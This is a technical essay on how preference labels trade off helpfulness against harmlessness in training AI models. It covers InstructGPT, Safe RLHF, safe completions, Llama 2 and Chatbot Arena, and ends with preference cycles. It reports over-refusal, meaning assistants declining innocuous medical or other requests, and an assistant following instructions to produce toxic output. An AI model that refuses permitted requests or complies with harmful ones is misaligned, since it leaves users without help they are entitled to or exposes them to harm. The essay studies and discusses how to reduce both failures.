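Labelers on OpenAI's InstructGPT project would have preferred the helpful answer when producing training data and the refusal in the final evaluation. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the evaluation, labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers say is what they really cared about.

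The researchers did not reward refusals in training because developers would probably want to adjust what an assistant refuses afterward, depending on how risky their application is. A model rewarded for refusing might also generalize too far and refuse innocuous requests, which researchers now call over-refusal. Harm was also hard to label. The team at first asked whether each output was "potentially harmful", but stopped because labelers had to guess how people would use the output.

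The finished assistant behaved much as these priorities would suggest. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps its greatest limitation is that it tends to follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Its output was less toxic than GPT-3's when it was asked to be respectful, but much more toxic when it was asked to be toxic. The paper doesn't compare it with an assistant trained on labels that put harmlessness first, so it's unclear how much of this behavior came from the priorities.

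### When help can outweigh harm

The evaluation instructions allowed some harm in exchange for help. Labelers were to rate the more helpful output higher if three conditions held:

- It is much more helpful than the other output.
- It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task doesn't seem to be in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

The painkiller question is medical, so the third condition fails and the refusal wins. If the user had asked how to clean a scorched pan, and the helpful answer included a tip that might scratch it, the helpful answer could win. (The instructions count damage to property as harm.)

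The first two conditions amount to an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness, but without numbers. Suppose a labeler scores both qualities from 1 to 5, and takes "much more helpful" to mean a lead of at least 3 points and "slightly less harmless" to mean a deficit of 1. One point of harmlessness is then worth 3 points of helpfulness, which in a weighted average gives harmlessness a weight of 0.75, since 0.75 × 1 equals 0.25 × 3. If another labeler counts a lead of 2 points as "much more", the weight is two thirds. The two labelers will disagree whenever the lead is exactly 2 points, and the instructions don't settle who is right.

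Unlike a weighted average, the rule also caps the difference in harmlessness that helpfulness can make up for. If "much more" means 2 points, a response that is 2 points less harmless loses no matter how helpful it is. This can produce a preference cycle, as with three responses that have these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness: a refusal (1, 5), a partial answer (3, 4) and a full answer (5, 3). The partial answer beats the refusal and the full answer beats the partial one, but the refusal beats the full answer.

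When outputs were about equally helpful but harmful in different ways, labelers had to judge which was more likely to hurt an end user, and mark a tie if this wasn't clear. The labeling interface also encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but the team dropped ties when it trained the reward model.

Under the instructions, labelers deciding borderline cases should also consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Someone with a burned hand might well choose the helpful answer, although the third condition rules it out.

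### Two rankings for the same pair

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University tried to spare labelers this tradeoff. They collected prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and had Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave such answers, respond to them. More than 70 crowdworkers first checked each response, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

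The helpfulness ranking ignores harm, so even detailed instructions for making methamphetamine count as helpful. In the harmlessness ranking, a safe response always ranks above an unsafe one.

The helpful answer about the burn wins the first ranking but probably loses the second, because one of the 14 categories covers the misuse of drugs. Labelers don't have to say which response is better overall, and the dataset records that the two qualities conflict. However, the safety label doesn't record how serious the harm is, so a careless line about leftover tablets gets the same "unsafe" label as a recipe for methamphetamine.

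### Maximizing help within a limit on harm

Ouyang and colleagues suggested that developers could maximize reward while limiting how often an assistant does something harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model that gives more harmful responses higher scores.

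Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, but a limit on harm needs one. The cost model's loss therefore has extra terms that push the cost of unsafe responses above 0 and the cost of safe ones below 0. This is equivalent to comparing each response with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of 0 or less. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

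maximize the average of R(x, y), subject to the average of C(x, y) ≤ L.

Here x is a prompt, y is the assistant's response, R is the reward, C is the cost and L is a limit the developer chooses. To solve this, the algorithm gives each response a combined score of R − λC, where λ is a penalty weight that can't be negative. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

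The table shows how this works with made-up rewards and costs for the painkiller pair.

| | Reward | Cost | Score when λ = 0.5 | Score when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −1 | −4 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Helpful answer | 2 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.50 |

The helpful answer scores higher when λ is 0.5, the refusal scores higher when λ is 1, and they tie when λ is two thirds. λ is therefore another exchange rate between help and harm, but the algorithm adjusts it to meet the limit. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later project on safety preferences, used the same algorithm. Both projects divide the training loss by 1 + λ, so at the tie the reward has a weight of 0.6 and the cost has a weight of 0.4.

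Limiting only the average cost lets the assistant give some responses that exceed the limit. Suppose it sees only this prompt and can give only these two responses. With a limit of 0, it could give the helpful answer up to 89% of the time, because the refusal's very low cost offsets the helpful answer's higher cost. With a limit of −3, it could do so at most 22% of the time. Under the original goal, which applied to every response, it could never do so.

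### What separate labels achieved

Both projects reported how often labelers agreed:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | One overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 62.39% | 60.91% | not reported |
| Dai and colleagues | 69.00% | 66.53% | 61.65% |

Labelers in the second project agreed more when they judged the qualities separately. But labelers who ranked the qualities separately in the first project agreed only about as often as those who gave a single preference in the second, so separating the qualities doesn't guarantee high agreement. Dai and colleagues also found in early consultations that crowdworkers might struggle to understand the "artificially decoupled" qualities, and wrote a guide explaining the difference. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that an overall impression affects ratings of individual qualities.

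Crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the assistant's responses to the test prompts harmful after its three rounds of training, compared with 53.08% for Alpaca-7B. Human evaluators also found the assistant more helpful, so it hadn't become safe just by refusing everything.

Ji and colleagues compared the two ways of labeling, with GPT-4 as the judge. An assistant trained on separate labels beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness in 85.57% of comparisons and on harmlessness in 82.57%. An assistant trained on a single mixed preference beat it in 65.07% and 68.64%, respectively. The labels may not explain all of this difference, because the assistants also used different training algorithms. Dai and colleagues tested the algorithm separately by replacing λ with seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100. None balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable penalty.

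These results are from 2023, and the starting model was small and had poor safety training, so it had a lot of room for improvement. They are weak evidence about whether separate labels would help a current assistant.

### How labels can cause over-refusal

If 70% of labelers choose the refusal over the helpful answer, the best-fitting reward gap is about 0.85 in the refusal's favor. That gap penalizes the good advice about cooling the burn along with the line about the tablets. If labelers usually prefer refusals when a prompt mentions medicine, a reward model can fit the labels by scoring refusals higher on all medical questions. To prevent this, the dataset needs other pairs in which labelers prefer a harmless answer to a refusal.

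Ji and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an assistant on an earlier Anthropic dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The assistant often declined to answer or gave too little detail. They note that some messages in the dataset were not strongly related to either quality, so labelers' preference for refusals may not have been the cause.

According to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), existing methods only partly reduce over-refusal. The paper proposes rewarding a model for considering risky interpretations of a request in its reasoning, as long as it then gives a safe answer. The resulting model refused less often than models with standard safety training.

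The developer Reflection mixes harmless, gray-area and harmful prompts in its safety training to discourage both over-refusal and harmful help, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In an early experiment, it replaced its safety teacher model with one about five times larger and kept the training data and method the same. The over-refusal rate fell by 48.7% in relative terms, but performance on harmful requests became 3.1% worse. Over-refusal therefore depends on the teacher model's capability as well as on the labels.

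### Scoring each response on its own

OpenAI later changed its approach to refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company had trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This made the models sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material, but refused when a prompt asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

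The newer method, safe completions, judges the response instead of the prompt. During reinforcement learning, each response gets a reward of

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A response that complies fully with OpenAI's written policy has a safety score of 1, a severe violation has a score of 0, and minor violations fall in between. A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or indirectly by explaining a refusal and offering good alternatives.

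The scores below are illustrative and assume that the policy treats the line about the tablets as a minor violation.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that suggests asking a pharmacist | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Helpful answer with the line about tablets | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Burn advice that explains why not to take the tablets | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

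A labeler who sees only the first and third responses has to reward one of the faults. An assistant in training can write other responses, and the last one earns the highest reward because it has neither fault. Reinforcement learning can encourage such a response only if the assistant sometimes writes one. OpenAI therefore first fine-tunes the assistant on examples of three kinds of response: full answers, safe high-level guidance, and refusals with a reason and alternatives.

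Multiplying the scores also determines how much extra helpfulness can make up for lower safety. A response with half the safety score needs twice the helpfulness score to earn the same reward, and a safety score of 0 makes the reward 0 however helpful the response is. If the grader gave the helpful answer 0.5 for safety instead of 0.6, its reward would fall to 0.45, below that of the refusal that mentions a pharmacist.

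If a user says they want to cause harm, the policy calls for a refusal even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents that operate a computer, but scores safety as either 0 or 1, so a single forbidden action cancels the whole reward. An agent that abandons a task it could have finished safely also loses reward. A request that is itself harmful cannot be completed acceptably, so the agent learns to refuse such requests from separate examples. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative than safe completions. It keeps the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and tries to make the refusals more constructive.

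Other researchers grade harm in more detail. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) rates responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5. A near-refusal that reveals a minor risky detail gets a 2, and vague or incomplete help gets a 3. Unlike a safe-or-unsafe label, this scale separates the line about tablets from a drug recipe. But it measures only harmful help, so the good advice about the burn would earn no credit.

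### What OpenAI measured

To test safe completions, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, then had a language model grade their responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The version trained to give safe completions was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe on other prompts. The exception was malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, where it was slightly less safe, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably less severe. Its helpfulness was slightly higher on benign and unclear prompts, and more than 1 point higher on a 4-point scale on malicious ones.

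Part of that last gain comes from how the scale is defined. A refusal with no explanation gets a 1, and one that adds safety information gets at least a 2. The new method teaches models to add such information, so their scores should rise even if users with malicious intent don't find the responses more useful.

The researchers also averaged helpfulness only over responses that the grader had labeled safe. This separates helpfulness from safety, but it leaves out useful answers with a mildly harmful detail, so the averages don't show whether such an answer is better than a refusal.

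Human reviewers, who weren't shown OpenAI's policy, also judged responses to 2,000 prompts from the same pool, all related to illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other in 30%, leaving about 17% as ties. They also chose which response better balanced helpfulness and safety, and usually preferred the safe completion. Ties were allowed but discouraged.

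GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, showed larger gains over o3. On prompts with unclear intent, for example, its safety rate was 9 percentage points higher. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison between the matched versions is better evidence for the method. All these results come from OpenAI's own evaluation.

### Who decides how much harm to accept

When labelers give a single preference, each one decides how to weigh risk against benefit and can take into account that the user is in pain. But labelers may accept different levels of risk for the same benefit, so the reward model learns from a mixture of standards. OpenAI's question about balance has the same problem.

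Separate labels postpone the tradeoff until someone sets the cost limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) calls this limit a "predefined safety threshold", but the labels don't determine what it should be. Dai and colleagues used a limit of 0 in their first round of training and −3 in the next two. In the painkiller example, the same change cuts the maximum share of helpful answers from 89% to 22%, even though the labels stay the same.

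People can challenge the limit, as they can an explicit weight, but it is hard to interpret because it applies to an average on a scale the cost model learned. Few people could tell from a limit of −3 what the assistant may say about leftover tablets. Labelers also keep some influence, since their safety labels determine which responses have a cost above 0.

A developer may not have to set the tradeoff during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes a response. This could let developers adjust refusals for each application, as Ouyang and colleagues wanted, but someone would still have to choose each setting.

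When a better third response is available, a developer could avoid the conflict by comparing each original response with it. Almost every labeler would prefer good burn advice with a warning about the tablets to either original, so two easy comparisons would replace one hard one. The labels would show that both originals are worse than the third response, but would reveal very little about which original is better.

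Sometimes no third response exists. If the user asks only how many of the tablets to take, and the policy forbids giving any number, the assistant can only explain why it won't answer and suggest asking a pharmacist. The developer still has to decide whether a good refusal should score higher than an answer with a small risk.

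## Pairs in which both answers are unacceptable, in Llama 2 and Chatbot Arena

A labeler who compares a bare refusal with a risky answer may think that neither should reach a user. The same can happen with the burn pair. If a developer requires an acceptable answer to give safe treatment advice and say when to see a doctor, answer A fails the second requirement and answer B fails the first. A labeler can still choose the better answer, but that choice doesn't show that both are unacceptable.

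### Two pairs with the same gap

Suppose 73% of labelers prefer A to B. In another pair, both answers to the same question are good, with safe advice and a list of warning signs, and 73% of labelers prefer the one with the clearer layout. The table shows scores for all four answers, where any score below 0 is unacceptable.

| Pair | Preferred answer | Other answer | Reward gap | Predicted preference |
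|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good answers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Answers A and B | −1 | −2 | 1 | 73% |

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the two pairs produce the same training step, and a reward model could equally give A a 3 and B a 2.

Training on this label can make the assistant worse. Suppose the assistant writes only A and B, both before and after training. If it starts by writing them equally often and DPO with β = 1 fits the gap exactly, it will end up writing A 73% of the time. Fewer users will be told to put ice on a burn, but the share who get no advice about doctors will rise from 50% to 73%. The label doesn't train the assistant to write an answer without either fault.

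One step in Meta's training of its Llama 2 assistants could reinforce unacceptable responses even more directly. As *Llama 2* describes, the team sampled several responses to a prompt, picked the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the assistant on it as the "new gold standard". If every sample is unacceptable, the assistant learns to imitate the least bad one. Drawing more samples helps only if the assistant sometimes writes an acceptable response.

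### Llama 2's three safety categories

Meta collected preferences about safety separately from preferences about helpfulness, and told the safety labelers to concentrate on adversarial prompts. Labelers chose the better response, and Meta also recorded which of the responses were safe:

| Safety of the two responses | Share of the safety data |
|---|---|
| Preferred response safe, other unsafe | 18% |
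| Both safe | 47% |
| Both unsafe | 35% |

A fourth combination is missing because Meta excluded every pair in which the labeler preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. The team believed that people would also consider the safer response better. The rule may be reasonable for bomb-making instructions, but it also excludes considered judgments that some help is worth a small risk. If a labeler preferred the helpful answer about leftover painkillers to the bare refusal, and Meta's guidelines counted that answer as unsafe, Meta would exclude the pair from the safety data.

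About two thirds of the pairs with at least one unsafe response had two (35 out of 53). Meta trained its safety reward model on all of its safety data, apparently including these pairs. The ranking loss treated the less bad response as the chosen one, just as it would treat a safe response paired with an unsafe one. The reward model therefore learned to score one unsafe response above another in about a third of Meta's safety pairs.

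Comparing two unsafe responses is useful because an assistant that faces adversarial prompts will often write unsafe responses early in training, and reinforcement learning needs a signal for which of them are closer to being safe. For example, a vague hint about how to make a bomb is better than full instructions. The danger is treating the vague hint as good. Meta guarded against this with safety labels and an added loss term that trained the reward model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

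When both responses in a pair were safe, labelers often had little reason to prefer either one on safety grounds. Meta found that making helpfulness data 10% of the safety reward model's training set especially improved the model's accuracy on these pairs.

### How Arena voters reject both answers

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where people compare language models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes that one is better, that they are tied, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote and uses the votes to rank the models.

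*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed about 1.8 million of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters called 18.7% of the pairs a tie and said both answers were bad in another 17.0%, so more than a third of the votes had no winner.

A "both are bad" vote gives information about quality that a preference doesn't. When the researchers divided pairs of models into thirds by strength, voters chose "both are bad" 20.4% of the time in the weakest third and 14.5% in the strongest.

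Rankings usually don't distinguish a tie from a "both are bad" vote. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues calculated, each counts as half a win for both models, and Arena's public ranking code from that period did the same. Suppose one model wins 30 of 100 votes, its opponent wins 10, and the other 60 have no winner. The first model gets 30 wins plus 60 half-wins, or 60%, which puts it about 70 points ahead on Arena's scale. Its lead is the same whether voters liked both answers in those 60 cases or rejected both.

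This affects what the models' scores mean more than it affects their order. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) made several corrections to the Bradley-Terry model and found that modeling ties accounted for most of the improvement in predicting new votes. The order of the leaderboard barely changed. A leaderboard can rank models correctly even if the best one often gives unacceptable answers.

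It is unclear whether Arena changed how it counts these votes in 2025 or 2026. Its open-source ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, still uses the Bradley-Terry model. A separate update added a range of possible ranks for each model, which shows when two models are too close to separate. That update concerns ties between models on the leaderboard, not voters who call two answers a tie. Anyone comparing scores from different years can check Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for changes in method.

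### A standard that rises over time

Voting "both are bad" requires a standard for what is good enough, and that standard can change. Chen and colleagues describe the vote with a simple rule. If q(A) and q(B) are the qualities a voter sees in the two answers, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept, then the voter rejects both when

max(q(A), q(B)) < r.

Suppose a voter thinks A has a quality of −1 and B a quality of −2. If their standard is −1.5, A is acceptable and they pick it. If their standard is 0, they reject both, although they still think A is better. They can't report both opinions with Arena's buttons.

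To find out whether voters' standards had changed, the researchers tracked votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs with enough votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed about the same, as one would expect if people who used to pick the less bad answer had started to reject both.

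Preferences were much more stable. In 2024, among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

The increase was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, which suggests that harder prompts weren't the only cause. However, the log omits the text of the prompts, so Chen and colleagues could control for difficulty only through labels such as "complex" or "math". The increase also appeared when they followed individual voters, identified by network address, so a change in who was voting can't explain all of it. The data don't show whether people had raised their standards or become better at noticing flaws.

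Better models did not reduce the overall rejection rate. The researchers estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers 20.6% of the time in August 2024, compared with 19.4% at the start. These figures are two years old and the models on the site have changed completely since then, so the figures are a poor guide to how often voters reject both answers today.

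### Dropping ties or splitting them

Votes without a winner also affect how far apart two models appear to be. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 votes for a winner. The median tie rate was 11.4%, but it was 21.1% among pairs in which neither model won more than 60% of the votes that named a winner. Dropping ties therefore loses some information about how close two models are.

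Lee measures closeness by the margin, which is how far a model's share of the votes is from 50%. If a model gets 60% of the votes that aren't ties, its margin is 10 points when the analyst drops the ties. If 20% of all votes are ties and the analyst splits them evenly instead, the model's share is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50%, or 58%, and its margin is 8 points. Splitting the ties always multiplies the margin by the share of votes that aren't ties.

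In Lee's data, a tenth of the pairs had a margin below 13.3 points when Lee dropped ties and below 10.5 points when Lee split them. A tie rate of 21% would produce about the same reduction. The exact values are uncertain because a tenth of 34 pairs is only three or four, and because the paper's main results give 8.2 points instead of 13.3 for what should be the same figure. The direction of the change is certain because it follows from the arithmetic.

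Lee also concludes that splitting ties raises the number of judgments needed to detect a difference reliably, from 186 to 300 for those margins. Lee overstates this increase because the calculation treats every judgment as a win or a loss, and a tie counted as half a win for each side adds less variance than either. After correcting for this, an analyst with a 10-point margin and a 20% tie rate needs about 330 votes in total, whether or not they split ties.

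Whether to drop ties or split them should depend on the question. Dropping ties shows which model people favor when they have a preference, while splitting them shows how far one model leads the other across all votes. Neither method shows how often both models fail, so an analyst who wants to know that has to count "both are bad" votes separately.

### One option with several meanings

Counting those votes works only if the option has one meaning. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026), human labelers compared 1,500 pairs of responses to reasoning problems, with the correct answer in view. They could choose one of the responses, a tie, or "Both bad / cannot judge". Under the instructions, the last option covered both pairs in which the two responses were wrong or malformed and problems that the labeler couldn't judge reliably.

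Labelers chose this label for 8.3% of the pairs. It doesn't show whether both responses were wrong or the labeler couldn't judge them. The developer needs a better answer in the first case and a more knowledgeable labeler in the second, where one of the responses might be excellent.

Combining "both bad" and "cannot judge" into one option did little harm in this study, which only checked whether people agreed with an automatic scoring method. The researchers counted both "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge" as half a win for each side, and people agreed with the automatic preference on 94.9% of the pairs. The combined option would be a poor choice for training data, because the developer would need to know whether the labeler found both responses bad or couldn't judge them.

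Even a clean "both bad" option would be ambiguous for the burn pair. A labeler who chooses it may think A is still clearly better, the two are equally bad, or their faults can't be compared. NVIDIA's "Neither response is valid" option is ambiguous in the same way.

### What to do with the pair

A developer has at least four ways to handle a pair with two unacceptable answers. Each keeps something different, as the burn pair shows if the labeler prefers A:

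| Method | What the training data record |
|---|---|
| Discard the pair | Nothing |
| Ask for a preference and whether each answer is acceptable | A is better than B, and neither is acceptable |
| Have the labeler write a better answer, C | C is better than A, and C is better than B |
| Mark each answer good or bad | A is bad, and B is bad |

Discarding the pair takes the least work and ensures that the assistant never learns from it to imitate the less bad answer. But it removes data from the prompts that the assistant handles worst. In Meta's safety data, it would have removed 35% of the pairs. The loss is more serious for a reward model than for DPO. A reward model has to score the bad responses that an assistant writes during training, and *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it hasn't been trained on the kinds of responses the current assistant produces.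 DPO trains the assistant directly on the chosen answer, so there is a stronger case for leaving the pair out.

Chen and colleagues suggest asking labelers to choose the better answer even when both are bad, and to judge separately whether each is acceptable. Labelers who have already read both answers can probably answer the extra questions quickly. Developers can then train on the preferences and use the acceptability labels to set the zero point of the reward scale, much as the cost model in *Safe RLHF* did for harm. They can also use the labels to sort ties into both-good and both-bad pairs before training on them.

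The main drawback is that acceptability labels may not mean the same thing a year later. One remedy is to keep showing labelers some of the same material and measure how their judgments change. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this on 18 models, using votes on other models to estimate the monthly change and then subtracting it. This reduced the average increase in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. Written requirements, such as that a response say when to see a doctor, might also keep the standard steadier than it was among Arena's voters, who had no such guidelines.

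Writing a better answer gives the assistant something good to imitate. For the burn pair, a labeler could spend a few minutes adding two sentences to A about when to see a doctor. A better answer to a question about drug interactions might take a pharmacist an hour. The labeler still has to rank the two originals separately, as with the better third response to the painkiller question. If people write all the preferred answers and models write all the rejected ones, a reward model could learn to favor a human writing style instead of better content.

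Meta compared 180 human-written answers with answers from its fine-tuned model and found that the model's were often just as good, so it moved more of its labeling budget to preferences. But the comparison wasn't limited to prompts on which the model had failed. A person is most likely to improve on the model when both of its answers are unacceptable, so it may make sense to save human-written answers for those pairs.

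The last method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), trains an assistant on single responses marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Like DPO, KTO scores each response against a reference model, but it compares that score with a reference point instead of another response's score. Training pushes good responses above the reference point and bad ones below it, and the push weakens as a response moves further in the right direction. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes people as judging outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

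If both burn answers are marked bad, KTO makes both less likely, which DPO isn't designed to do. Marking single responses is also simple, and a developer can use feedback from users who saw only one answer. However, KTO doesn't learn from these two labels that A is better than B, or what a good answer would contain. To learn that, it needs good responses to this prompt or others. It also penalizes A as a whole, including its correct advice about cool water.

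If a developer can add only one thing to a forced choice, the acceptability questions seem best, because the developer can use the answers in several ways. They can discard the pairs that fail, send them to someone who can write a better response, or train with KTO, and they can decide after seeing how many pairs fail.

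## Preference cycles when answers trade off three qualities

The burn pair is hard to judge on accuracy and completeness alone. When clarity is a third quality, a labeler can clearly prefer one answer in every pair and still be unable to name the best answer, because the preferences form a cycle.

Suppose the labeler also sees answer C, which has short numbered steps and is the easiest to follow. It says when to see a doctor but gives fewer warning signs than B. It also tells the user to apply ice and then butter, another home remedy that is bad for burns, so it is less accurate than B. Answer A is a plain paragraph, and B is long and badly organized. Here are illustrative scores:

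| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer B | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Answer C | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A labeler with no strong view about how to weight the three qualities might prefer whichever answer wins on more of them. A beats B on accuracy and clarity. B beats C on accuracy and completeness. C beats A on completeness and clarity. The labeler therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a preference cycle.

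Counting the qualities each answer wins can produce a cycle because it ignores the size of each lead, so A's 1-point lead over B on clarity counts as much as B's 3-point lead on completeness. A weighted sum can't produce a cycle because it gives each answer a single total. With equal weights, all three answers here get 10.

### Why single scores can't fit the cycle

To reproduce these preferences, a reward model would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). The first two inequalities imply that r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third. In terms of reward gaps,

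[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0,

so the three gaps can't all be positive.

Training with the Bradley-Terry formula still produces scores. If all three answers have the same score, the loss is 0.69 on each pair, or 2.08 in total. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, the loss falls to 0.31 on two pairs but rises to 2.13 on the third, for a total of 2.75. Any unequal scores give a higher total loss than equal ones, because the loss grows faster on a pair the model gets wrong than it shrinks on a pair it gets right.

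The best fit is therefore the same score for all three answers. This also holds when labelers disagree, as long as the majority is equally large in each pair. The reward model then predicts an even split for every pair, even if the labeler was sure of every choice. DPO uses the same formula, so these labels would not push it to raise the probability of any of the three answers relative to the others.

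### Cycles in people's choices

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) used evidence of preference cycles to argue that a single score per option can't describe many people's preferences, even approximately. May's theory predicts cycles when people judge options by many criteria, and the experiment concerned choices among partners who differed on three qualities.

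In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce preference cycles. The first experiment used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a colored part of a disc, which made small differences in chance easy to ignore. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when the chances were similar and the better chance when the chances were far apart.

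Of 18 Harvard undergraduates, eight showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session and took part in the main experiment. Each judged every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and five of these cases were statistically significant on Tversky's test. For example, one participant chose the larger prize at least 75% of the time between neighboring gambles, but chose the gamble with the best odds over the one with the largest prize 85% of the time.

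The second experiment is closer to preference labeling. Tversky asked 36 undergraduates to choose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. The instructions called intellectual ability the most important factor but warned that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen students tended to ignore small differences in ability and follow large ones. Tversky gave them new sets of five applicants, designed to produce cycles, and had them judge each pair three times. About 31% of the triples were cyclic, compared with the 20% Tversky would have expected if the students had a stable order of preference but didn't always follow it.

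None of the students realized that their preferences formed cycles. When Tversky explained the rule to one of them, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

The evaluation instructions for InstructGPT could produce cycles because they let greater helpfulness make up for a small difference in harmlessness but not a large one. Guidelines that put accuracy first would be safer if they told labelers to ignore minor errors rather than small differences in accuracy. Labelers could then rank answers by the number of serious errors and break ties by completeness, which can't produce a cycle.

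Tversky also proved a more general result about people who compare two options one quality at a time, decide how much each difference matters, and add up the results. With three or more qualities, this method avoids all cycles only if the importance of a difference is proportional to its size, which makes the method equivalent to a weighted sum. A labeler who thinks a 4-point lead in accuracy matters more than twice as much as a 2-point lead will therefore have a preference cycle among some possible answers, though perhaps not among those in the dataset.

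### A rule, a mixture of orders, or noise

Labels pooled from several people can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three labelers judge the burn answers, and each cares about only one quality. The first ranks them by accuracy (A, B, C), the second by completeness (B, C, A), and the third by clarity (C, A, B). Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

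One person's choices can also form a cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a professor who always meets a student at the closest of three places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places changes with the day. Over many meetings, she chooses the first place over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each two thirds of the time. A labeler whose attention shifts among accuracy, completeness and clarity could produce a cycle in the same way.

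Noise can also cause cycles. If a labeler picks at random in all three burn pairs, two of the eight possible results are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time. A single set of three labels therefore can't distinguish noise from a cyclic rule.

Repeated labels can help test whether the choices that form a cycle could each come from a consistent order. Any consistent order includes at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. So if every choice comes from some consistent order, the shares of choices for A over B, B over C, and C over A can add up to at most 2, even if the order changes from one choice to the next.

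| Source of the cycle | What repeated labels look like | Sum of the three shares |
|---|---|---|
| One labeler's rule | The same person repeats the same cycle | Close to 3 |
| A mixture of consistent orders | The cycle appears only in the totals | At most 2 |
| Random picks | Cycles appear in both directions | About 1.5 |

A person can fail this test even when their majority choices follow a consistent order. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. They then choose C over A 30% of the time, so the shares for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 2.1, which no mixture of consistent orders can produce.

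Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's gambling data. Six of the eight participants exceeded the limit at least once, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. The participant with the 85% preference for the best odds had sums of up to 2.15, which chance could easily explain with 20 choices per pair.

They also reanalyzed 107 data sets that pooled choices across people, including May's, and found significant violations in four. Finally, they repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 people they had not screened and added two new sets of gambles. One person violated the limit significantly, in two of the three sets.

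These results show that cyclic preferences are rarely needed to explain the data, but such preferences may not be rare. A labeler who followed a cyclic rule a third of the time and picked at random otherwise would pass, because the shares would add up to exactly 2. A group would also pass if a third of its people always cycled in the same direction and the rest split evenly. The researchers acknowledge that a mixture including cyclic preferences might fit too. They also recommend letting people report indifference, since forced choices between nearly equal options can create artificial cycles.

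### Cycles in language-model judges

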